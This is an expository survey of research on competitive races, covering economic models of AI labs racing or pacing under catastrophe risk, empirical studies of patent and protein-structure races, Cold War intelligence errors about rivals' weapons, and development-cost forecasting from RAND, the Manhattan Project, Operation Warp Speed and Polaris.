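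Such behaviour can be rational for each firm separately. Suppose two firms could build a machine that fails half the time. If it works, its builder gains 100, and if it fails, both firms lose 150. The builder expects to lose 25, so a firm with no rival would not build it. But if the rival is certain to build the machine, a firm that stays out expects to lose 75. Entering a race it has an even chance of winning reduces that expected loss to 50. Both firms would be better off if nobody built the machine, but neither can stop the other from building it by staying out.

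### When firms race and when they pace

A firm in that example will also stay out if it expects its rival to stay out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether mutual restraint can last. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leader's technology is ahead of safety research, and the risk can rise as the gap widens. Pacing means slowing down enough to stay level with safety research.

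A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's technology advances, with α larger than β. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two thresholds. Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally costly.

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing lasts.** This is the extra profit growth that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller, racing pays even for the two together.
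- **Above (1 − g)α, universal racing breaks down.** This is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is larger, the leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, whatever its rival does, and pacing can last.
- **Between the two, either can last.** A firm that expects pacing will pace, and a firm that expects a race will race.

In one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. With a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level each get 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, in multiples of their initial profit per unit of time. Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down first, because a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than by racing.

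Faster safety research makes pacing easier by lowering both thresholds, and more patience about profits also helps. But where the hazard rises steadily with the gap, racing can be self-sustaining even if safety research is almost as fast as development. Pacing also fails if the technology is already too far ahead, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long.

In the middle range, pacing depends on each firm's fear that cheating will set off a race, and hidden progress weakens that fear. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm develops technology internally for a fixed time before deploying it, and its rival can see the technology only then. A cheat can use that time to build a lead that its rival cannot later remove. In the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety level, a cheat gets 0.345 if its rival notices immediately and 0.417 if its rival never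 notices. Pacing gives 0.40, so cheating is better if the delay is longer than about 0.6 units of time. Delay makes no difference at the extremes, since firms cannot sustain pacing at a low hazard and can sustain it at a high one even if they never see each other's progress.

This gives rivals a reason to let outsiders inspect their unreleased work. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, complicates the case for openness. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every outcome is a race that continues until the disaster happens. At intermediate trust, the firms could either stop immediately or race endlessly. Faster detection can then make things worse, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see.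 Stopping becomes self-sustaining again only when detection is faster still.

The models assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on it, whereas real developers disagree widely about it. A firm that believed the hazard was below the lower threshold would race, and its rival could not easily tell it apart from a firm that never stops.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between a race and a binding common rule. Its model runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when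 it reaches each level of capability.

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before it is worth accepting. Under a common rule the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate r. For a racing laboratory it is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, the first term is 0.75 points, because each one counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second term, the fear of losing the prize, adds 7.5 points. A racing laboratory therefore demands about 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would together.

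| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One restrained, two free to respond | 0.06% and 35% | About 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves little. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and by Gan's formula they finish about two months later. The chance of catastrophe falls by 27% as much as it would if the same cut applied to all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

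Gan's inputs are scenario values, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their computing power on capability, the share assumed for the 18-month scenario. The 18 months is therefore an assumption about how long a race would take, and the 69 months is the model's result given that assumption.

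That result depends on several other assumptions. It assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and so grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, which lets laboratories finish while using so little of it for research. If time added nothing to safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so racing laboratories would not do it and a common rule would not require it. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 25%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The rule also maximises only the laboratories' own payoffs, so 69 months is not the best timeline for society.

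In Gan's model, if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, the race would slow as much as under a common rule, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals.

All these models assume that competitors weigh the size of the danger before deciding how fast to go. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study of paired volunteers, gives some reason to doubt this. Participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but a growing risk. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the prediction that choices would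 differ between these risk levels, or the idea that participants' attitudes to risk explained their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind mattered more. However, the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how people respond when one competitor's choices endanger everyone.

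## How do rivals behave in real races?

Race theory does not settle how a firm will respond to a rival, so economists have to study real races. These are hard to find because, although the winner gets a patent or a publication, the loser often drops the project and leaves no public trace.

### How common are races?

*Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) identifies some of the losers of patent races. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so a second firm can apply to patent the same invention without knowing that it is too late. The examiner then rejects the overlapping claims because they are not new, and cites the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million examination documents for such rejections and counted two applications as a race if they were no more than 18 months apart. In one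 case, Cardiac Pacemakers applied in April 2005 for a patent covering a way of identifying events in the heart, and Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both got patents, but Pacesetter had to give up part of its claims.

By this measure, 10–11% of American patents were in races. The share was 15.7% in computers, 13% in communications and 10.1% in semiconductors, but only 4.9% in biotechnology. The method misses any race in which one firm dropped out before applying, and it counts firms that never knew they had a competitor. Two firms can reach the same idea independently, which Merton called a "multiple", without either of them hurrying. The 10–11% figure therefore indicates how often firms work on the same thing at the same time better than it indicates how often a rival changes what they do.

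Losing a patent race does less harm than the simplest models assume, since 67% of the losers still got a patent, though a narrower one. Thompson and Kuhn measured the effect of winning by comparing pairs of applications filed within six months of each other, where the order seems to be mostly luck. Each of the 100 firms with the most patents won about half of its races, with roughly the spread that coin tosses would give. Winners then did 14% more related research than losers, judging by how often each firm later cited its own patent. Winners' later work also stayed closer to the original invention, while losers seemed to look for ways around the winner's patent.

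Winning a race had no measurable effect on a firm's total R&D spending or profits. Large firms are in many races at once and win about as many as they lose, so a race that decides a project's future can have little effect on the company's accounts.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found races among scientists in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit each structure they work out in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein counted a race when separate teams deposited the same structure before any of them could have seen the others' results. From 1999 to 2017, 3,279 of 67,297 projects (about 5%) were in such races.

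Here too the loser got a substantial share of the reward. Papers by losing teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44% of the combined total. The split also depended on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

### Do firms respond to each other?

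People often describe the drug industry as a typical case of racing. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested this with ten large drug companies' internal records of the spending and results of individual research programmes over more than 17 years. If the companies were matching each other's efforts, their spending on the same kind of drug should have risen and fallen together.

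Cockburn and Henderson found that rival drug companies' spending levels were only weakly correlated. This correlation disappeared once they accounted for technological opportunity, such as a scientific advance that makes a disease easier for everyone to treat. They found no correlation between changes in one company's spending and changes in another's. What a company spent on a programme depended heavily on what it had spent before, perhaps because research teams are costly to build up and break up.

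A company's research was also more productive when its rivals were getting good results. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success should leave less to discover, so Cockburn and Henderson concluded that the companies were learning from each other. Their data cover the search for promising drugs but not clinical trials, where competition may work differently. Cockburn and Henderson also pointed out that some race models predict little visible reaction between rivals, so the results are evidence against companies simply matching each other's budgets but don't rule out subtler strategies.

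Disk drives look more like a race. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that manufacturers trailing the leader innovated more, even after accounting for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many new entrants. Firms have less reason to watch a particular rival in those conditions, which suggests that followers were partly reacting to the leader, though catching up may also be easier than moving ahead. The finding fits Doraszelski's model, in which a follower may work harder than a leader, better than it fits models in which the follower gives up.

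Neither study shows whether the leader would have advanced faster or slower without a rival. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, tried to answer this for Intel, which together with its smaller rival AMD sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. Nobody can observe the industry without AMD, so they built a model of the industry, fitted it to prices, sales and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004, and then removed AMD from the model.

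In the model, the best chip improves 4.2% faster when Intel is a monopoly than when it competes with AMD. Performance rises in steps of about 20%, and the best chip climbs 0.624 steps a quarter under the monopoly and 0.599 with AMD present. After ten years, the monopoly's best chip would be about one step ahead of the best chip under competition. The monopoly would also spend about twice as much on R&D as the two rivals combined, the opposite of what happens in the basic race model.

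The reason is that processors last a long time. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel's new chips had to compete with the ones people already owned. A monopolist has to keep improving its product to persuade them to upgrade, and it can charge a high price when they do. Competition from AMD lowers that price, which reduces the reward for a better chip. Even so, Goettler and Gordon estimated that without AMD, prices would be 50% higher and buyers would be $12 billion a year worse off, despite the faster progress.

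The model could easily have given the opposite result. With enough first-time buyers, or with customers who cared more about quality and less about price, two firms would innovate faster than one. The ease of copying matters too. Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other, which kept either from getting far ahead. Goettler and Gordon simulated two equally strong firms and reduced the benefit of copying to 40% of its estimated level. The two firms then innovated 11% faster than a monopoly. When they removed copying altogether, one firm eventually fell so far behind that it gave up, and the leader slowed down.

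### What competition does to quality

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the protein archive to measure how competition affects the work itself. They predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts known before the work began, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

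About 10% of the more promising structures were in races, compared with 6% of the others. Teams finished the more promising structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took about 1.8 years. These structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which depended mainly on how sharp the experimental data were and how well the proposed shape fitted them.

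The loss of quality is better established than the gain in speed. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same lead scientist, the time saved shrank to about a month and a half and was no longer statistically significant. The gap in quality was still about half a standard deviation.

Promising proteins may be harder to study, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the drop in quality. Hill and Stein tested this with publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who cared less about publishing first. Their quality fell less on promising proteins, whereas difficulty alone should have caused the same drop. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

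Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The first team's two months were therefore expensive for the field, although the first team did not pay for them.

### Reacting to a rival move by move

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* looks more closely at how people react during a race. Its 338 players, recruited online, competed in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize but could lose everything in a setback. The more often the winner had chosen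 unsafe development, the more likely a setback was.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. For example, a player who is level with the opponent and has just played safe might have a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development if the opponent also played safe. According to the fitted model, that chance would be about 65% if the opponent had played unsafe instead.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just played safe, being one step behind would raise the same 50% chance to about 57%. This increase was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being behind was, if anything, associated with a lower chance. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they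 present the results as associations, not proof of cause.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. People might have often chosen the unsafe move even with nobody to beat, because it paid more in every round whatever the opponent did. Two players who both chose it earned twice as much per round, before any setback, as two who both played safe.

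### How well do rivals judge each other?

Firms, scientists and governments can react only to what they believe about their rivals, and those beliefs can be far from the truth. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just submitted a paper. On average, they estimated a 27% chance that a competitor would publish the same result first. The chance in archive records was about 3%. They also expected the loser of a race to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, when the real difference was 21%. Someone who overestimates both the risk and the consequences of losing will hurry more than the competition justifies.

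Governments have more to lose than a biologist with a paper under review, and they employ people to find out what their rivals are doing. Three cases from the 1940s and 1950s are documented well enough to compare what governments believed about their rivals with what was true.

### The German atomic bomb

From 1939, scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. From 1940 it also controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. In May 1942 James Conant, a leader of the American programme, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

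By then Germany had largely left the race. In early 1942 its army had concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and had passed the work to a civilian research council. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the work with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who agreed to modest support for a reactor. The last German reactor, built in a cave at Haigerloch in 1945, never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's group had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

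The Allies knew little about what German physicists were doing, so they reasoned from what such able people could do. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, did find a clue in lists of university lectures. Most of his former colleagues were teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, which would have been unlikely during an all-out project. By early 1944 British intelligence believed that the German work was small in scale. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme, later wrote that he had to assume a full German effort until he knew for certain that there wasn't one. This was a reasonable assumption for planning, because wrongly dismissing a German bomb could have lost the war, even though it was a poor guide to what Germany was likely to be doing.

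Better evidence about the German bomb project came in November 1944, when an American mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The Americans had started their own project mainly because they feared a German bomb, but they continued it after that fear went away. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

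German scientists were just as wrong about the Americans. In 1945 the British held ten of the Germans at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. The transcripts, released in 1992, show that Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. He and his colleagues had thought their own research was ahead. They had not realized that the Allies had spent three years racing Germany to build a bomb, even though Germany had dropped out.

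### The first Soviet bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that an October 1946 estimate put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and that the forecast changed little after that. On 1 July 1949, a committee drawn from the CIA, the State Department, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission issued *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (CIA, 1949). The Soviet Union tested a bomb eight weeks later, on 29 August.

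The historian William Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that analysts had for several years thought a Soviet bomb possible by mid-1950 but unlikely before mid-1953. The test came ten months before the earlier date and almost four years before the later one. Even so, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter said a few weeks afterwards, "I don't think we were taken by surprise".

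The analysts erred partly because they did not know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The analysts were also watching the wrong material. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that making plutonium required large amounts of either heavy water or pure graphite. The CIA knew that the Soviet Union could produce heavy water on a large scale, but did not know that it had chosen to build a graphite reactor.

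A cruder method would have given a better forecast. In 1944 Conant and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. Their estimate did not depend on knowing which route a rival would take or what its spies had learned. Groves, who thought the Soviet Union was short of good uranium, expected it to take up to twenty years. The Soviet Union began its all-out programme in August 1945 and took four years.

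According to Burr, the Soviet leaders had hoped to keep the test secret so the United States would have no reason to speed up its own programme. They did not know that American aircraft were collecting radioactive particles from the air. The test set off the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111, according to the National Security Archive. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. He then ordered a policy review, which called for a huge increase in military spending, and in January 1950 he directed work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The underestimate had only delayed the American reaction. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon nine months later.

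### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials and politicians came to believe that a "missile gap" was opening. The government's official intelligence estimates of the Soviet force fell steeply over the next few years:

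| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already in place |

Even the last of these was too high. The Soviet Union had four operational launchers at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and a few test pads elsewhere that it might have used in a war. Compared with those four launchers, the February 1960 forecast was too high by a factor of 35 to 50, though it looked only sixteen months ahead. By then the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles on land and nearly a hundred shorter-range ones on submarines, so the gap was in America's favour.

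The analysts were broadly right about what Soviet industry could make but wrong about what the Soviet government wanted. The first Soviet long-range missile was enormous, expensive and slow to fuel, so the government built very few and waited for a better design. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country before their flights ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down one of the planes. When analysts found no missile bases in the photographs, they could not tell whether the bases didn't exist or were somewhere else. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones.

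Satellite photographs settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had. From August 1960 they covered more and more of the places where missiles might be, and in the summer of 1961 the US estimate fell by three-quarters or more, although the Soviet force had barely changed.

By then the false gap had affected American policy. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it in 1960, and as president he sped up and enlarged the programmes for Polaris submarine missiles and Minuteman land-based missiles. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead. American forecasters then made the opposite mistake, and for much of the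 1960s they underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would build, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974.

### Adding a rival to a forecast

Anyone who forecasts a race has to estimate both what each competitor is doing and what each believes about the others. In the worked example of the basic race, the expected wait was 8.6 years with one laboratory and 2.8 years with two rivals, who each worked harder. If a single laboratory wrongly believes it has a rival, as the Americans did after 1942, it works at the racing hazard rate of 0.18 a year, and the expected wait is 5.6 years. It also spends more than twice as much each year as it would if it knew the truth. A forecaster who shares the laboratory's mistake predicts 2.8 years, while one who knows there is no rival but assumes the laboratory knows it too predicts 8.6.

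No standard correction would fix errors in estimating a rival's progress, because they go in both directions. American analysts overestimated the German bomb project and the early Soviet missile force, but underestimated the Soviet bomb and the later missile force. A forecaster can widen the range of an estimate to allow for errors either way, but the 1960 missile forecast was wrong by far more than the factor of about 1.5 typical of cost forecasts ten years ahead.

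Mistakes about a rival matter much less when the forecast covers a whole industry. Only about one patent in ten and one protein structure in twenty was in a detectable race, and the effects were modest, such as finishing a structure a couple of months sooner or changing the rate of processor improvement by a few per cent. An industry's trend already reflects past competition between firms, so someone extending it does not need to know who is ahead. A forecaster trying to date one particular event, with two or three secretive competitors, cannot rely on an industry average.

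## Can a project or an industry keep to a development plan?

A project's managers should be able to predict its cost and completion date better than anyone else, because they know its budget, staff and test results, which rivals and outside forecasters usually have to guess. In the 1950s, economists at RAND checked the US military's predictions for its own weapons and found large errors, most of them optimistic.

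### Weapons programmes

*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), which RAND first issued in 1959, compares the earliest estimate of average production cost with the latest available figure for 22 types of aircraft and missile. On average, the latest figure was 6.5 times the earliest estimate. Some of the increase came from inflation, and more came from the military buying fewer weapons than planned, which raises the cost of each. Two analysts separately adjusted for both effects and got averages of 2.4 and 3.2. For comparison, a trend forecast for an established technology is typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years.

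The size of the error depended on how much new technology a weapon needed. Marshall and Meckling asked technical experts to classify the programmes:

| Technical advance | Programmes | Average cost ratio (two analysts) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 and 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 and 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 and 3.4 |

Estimates also improved as projects matured, though there is little direct evidence for this. For three of the ten most ambitious programmes, the earliest available estimate dated from fairly late in development, and their costs hardly changed after that. The other seven had average ratios of 6.7 and 4.4.

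Marshall and Meckling had data on delays for ten of the systems, which took 1.5 times as long as predicted on average and 2.5 times as long in the worst case. Performance came much closer to the forecasts. The military penalised contractors more for missing performance targets than for spending too much or finishing late, so when a project ran into trouble, contractors usually went over budget and schedule rather than reduce performance.

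Marshall and Meckling believed that estimators were fairly good at pricing a fixed design, but designs rarely stayed fixed. A guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds might end up weighing a ton, or new intelligence about enemy defences might call for extra equipment. Contractors also had a reason to bid low, because the government usually paid whatever their costs turned out to be. Multiplying every estimate by two or three would have corrected for the average optimism but still left large errors, because some programmes cost no more than expected and others cost six or seven times as much.

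A rival could also make a weapon less useful before it was finished. Around 1950, American planners were set on building intercontinental missiles with air-breathing engines. They did not foresee how quickly the Soviet Union would develop nuclear warheads and ballistic missiles, or how much more useful their own hydrogen bomb would make such missiles. Ballistic missiles made the air-breathing ones much less valuable.

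The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, still finds many of the same problems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes with a planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion. Major programmes that have delivered a first usable version took about 11 years on average, and those still in development are expected to take more than 12. The second average leaves out six programmes that have not set a new delivery date. Another eight have postponed tests or production decisions without officially postponing delivery by a similar amount, so more delays are likely. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new GPS satellite control system after 13 years of work and more than $7 billion in spending.

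The Defense Department also has a faster route, meant to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it did so with immature technology. GAO found that such programmes struggled to produce anything the armed forces could use. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full production within five years. This matches the pattern Marshall and Meckling found. The new figures are not ratios of actual to predicted cost, so they don't show whether estimates have improved since the 1950s. But according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the most expensive programmes have consistently exceeded their cost estimates and schedules since 1990.

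### Trying several approaches at once

If early estimates are this unreliable, a manager who picks the design that looks best on paper is largely guessing. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended starting several designs, testing them while they were still cheap, and choosing later. It recommended this when a project needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

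If three independent approaches each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 78%.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) re-examined Nelson's 1961 example of a fighter aircraft, which used the same 40%. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month the air force waits.

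| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

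Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. When the cost of delay is included, building three is best.

Scherer added the last row, pointing out that Nelson had ignored the option of building one prototype and starting another only if the first was disappointing. This plan is the cheapest but the slowest, and it is the best in the table only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. A rival that might finish first makes delay more expensive, so competition strengthens the case for working in parallel.

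The 78% figure also depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose all three rely on the same untested principle, which has a 50% chance of being right, and each has an 80% chance of working if the principle is right. Each approach still has a 40% chance of success, but the chance that at least one works falls to just under 50%. Adding more approaches that rely on the same principle could never raise it above 50%.

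### The Manhattan Project

In May 1942, American scientists had five possible ways of producing the explosive material for an atomic bomb. They expected each to cost about $100 million, and their opinion of which was best kept changing. Conant argued for continuing with all five, because dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse". At the end of 1941 the scientists had thought centrifuges one of the two most promising methods, but they cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. According to Scherer, poorer countries later preferred centrifuges.

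*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how little information the Manhattan Project's managers had for planning. In October 1942, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for a bomb. They said their estimate was probably right within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

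The project went on to enrich uranium by two methods and make plutonium in reactors, skipping the usual pilot plants to save time. At the Los Alamos laboratory, most of the work on the bomb itself went into a "gun" that would fire one piece of material into another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to crush a ball of plutonium.

By the spring of 1944 the Manhattan Project had missed all its original delivery dates. It had a gun design suitable for a uranium bomb, but neither method of enriching uranium was working well enough to supply the material. Plutonium would soon be available, but tests then showed that its atoms split spontaneously so often that a plutonium gun bomb would fizzle, and the project had no other working design for plutonium.

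The backup, implosion, saved the plutonium programme after Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks. He had also suggested using thermal diffusion, a uranium method the project had earlier rejected, for only the first part of the enrichment. By the spring of 1945, the best arrangement was to pass uranium through three different plants in turn. In Nelson's example, managers pick one design and abandon the rest, but Lenfle argues that they can also combine approaches or add new ones partway through.

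Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, including the following:

| Part of the project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant (uranium) | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic plant (uranium) | $478 million |
| Hanford reactors and chemical works (plutonium) | $390 million |
| Thermal diffusion plant (uranium) | $16 million |
| Los Alamos | $74 million |

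The four production efforts took about three-quarters of the money. The three largest cost four to five times the $100 million scientists expected in 1942, although these totals include running costs. The production efforts did not meet Nelson's condition that the early stages be cheap, because the project was building full-size factories before anyone knew whether they would work. Only the fear of a German bomb made that seem worthwhile. Parallel work on bomb designs cost much less, since all of Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the total.

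The Manhattan Project shows that a project can reach its goal after its schedule has failed, if it has kept some alternatives. It is a famous success that had an exceptional budget, so it is not evidence of how often parallel development works.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government used a similar strategy against Covid-19. In May 2020 it announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses and have the first ones ready by January 2021. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the programme supported six vaccines based on three technologies, in case one technology failed. Two of the three technologies had never been used in a licensed vaccine.

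The programme also overlapped steps that companies normally take one at a time. A company usually waits for approval before starting full-scale production, because a vaccine that fails makes the factory and its stock worthless. Perna (2021), the general who managed the operation, told the Senate in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* that the government had taken on this risk by paying for factories, staff and materials while the vaccines were still in early trials or had not yet reached them. The companies still ran the trials, testing each vaccine on a small group before starting a large trial.

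Regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. More than 20 million doses were ready by the end of that month, which just met the target of "tens of millions". But Merck, which had also received money from the programme, dropped its two vaccines in January 2021 because they had not worked well in early trials, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Vaccine Status*. American regulators never authorised the AstraZeneca and Sanofi-GSK vaccines, for which the government had contracts worth about $3.2 billion.

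By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Two months later, Perna gave a broader total of more than $31 billion in contracts. Even the higher figure was small compared with the economic damage from the pandemic. Delay was therefore very expensive, which by Nelson's reasoning was a reason to make many attempts in parallel.

The time the programme saved is harder to estimate. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, had an advance order from the government but did not take government money for development. Earlier research on a related coronavirus had also given every company a head start. The six vaccines were less independent than they looked, because they all trained the immune system to recognise the same "spike" protein, and all six might have failed if that had been the wrong target.

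### The Polaris planning system

Another way to control a project is to plan it in more detail. The best-known example is PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which the US Navy introduced in 1958 for Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile. Planners list every task and the tasks that must come before it. For each one, engineers give an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b, and the planners calculate

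expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A task that might take 4, 6 or 14 weeks therefore has an expected time of 7 weeks. The longest chain of tasks, the critical path, gives the expected completion date and shows managers which delays matter most.

The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, years ahead of the original plan, and supporters credited PERT with saving as much as two years. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky disagreed in *The Polaris System Development* (1972), after studying the programme's records and interviewing the people who ran it. He found that many of the engineers and contractors had made little use of PERT. He argued that PERT was useful mainly for persuading Congress, the Defense Department and the rest of the Navy that the programme was in expert hands, and that whether it worked hardly mattered as long as they believed it did.

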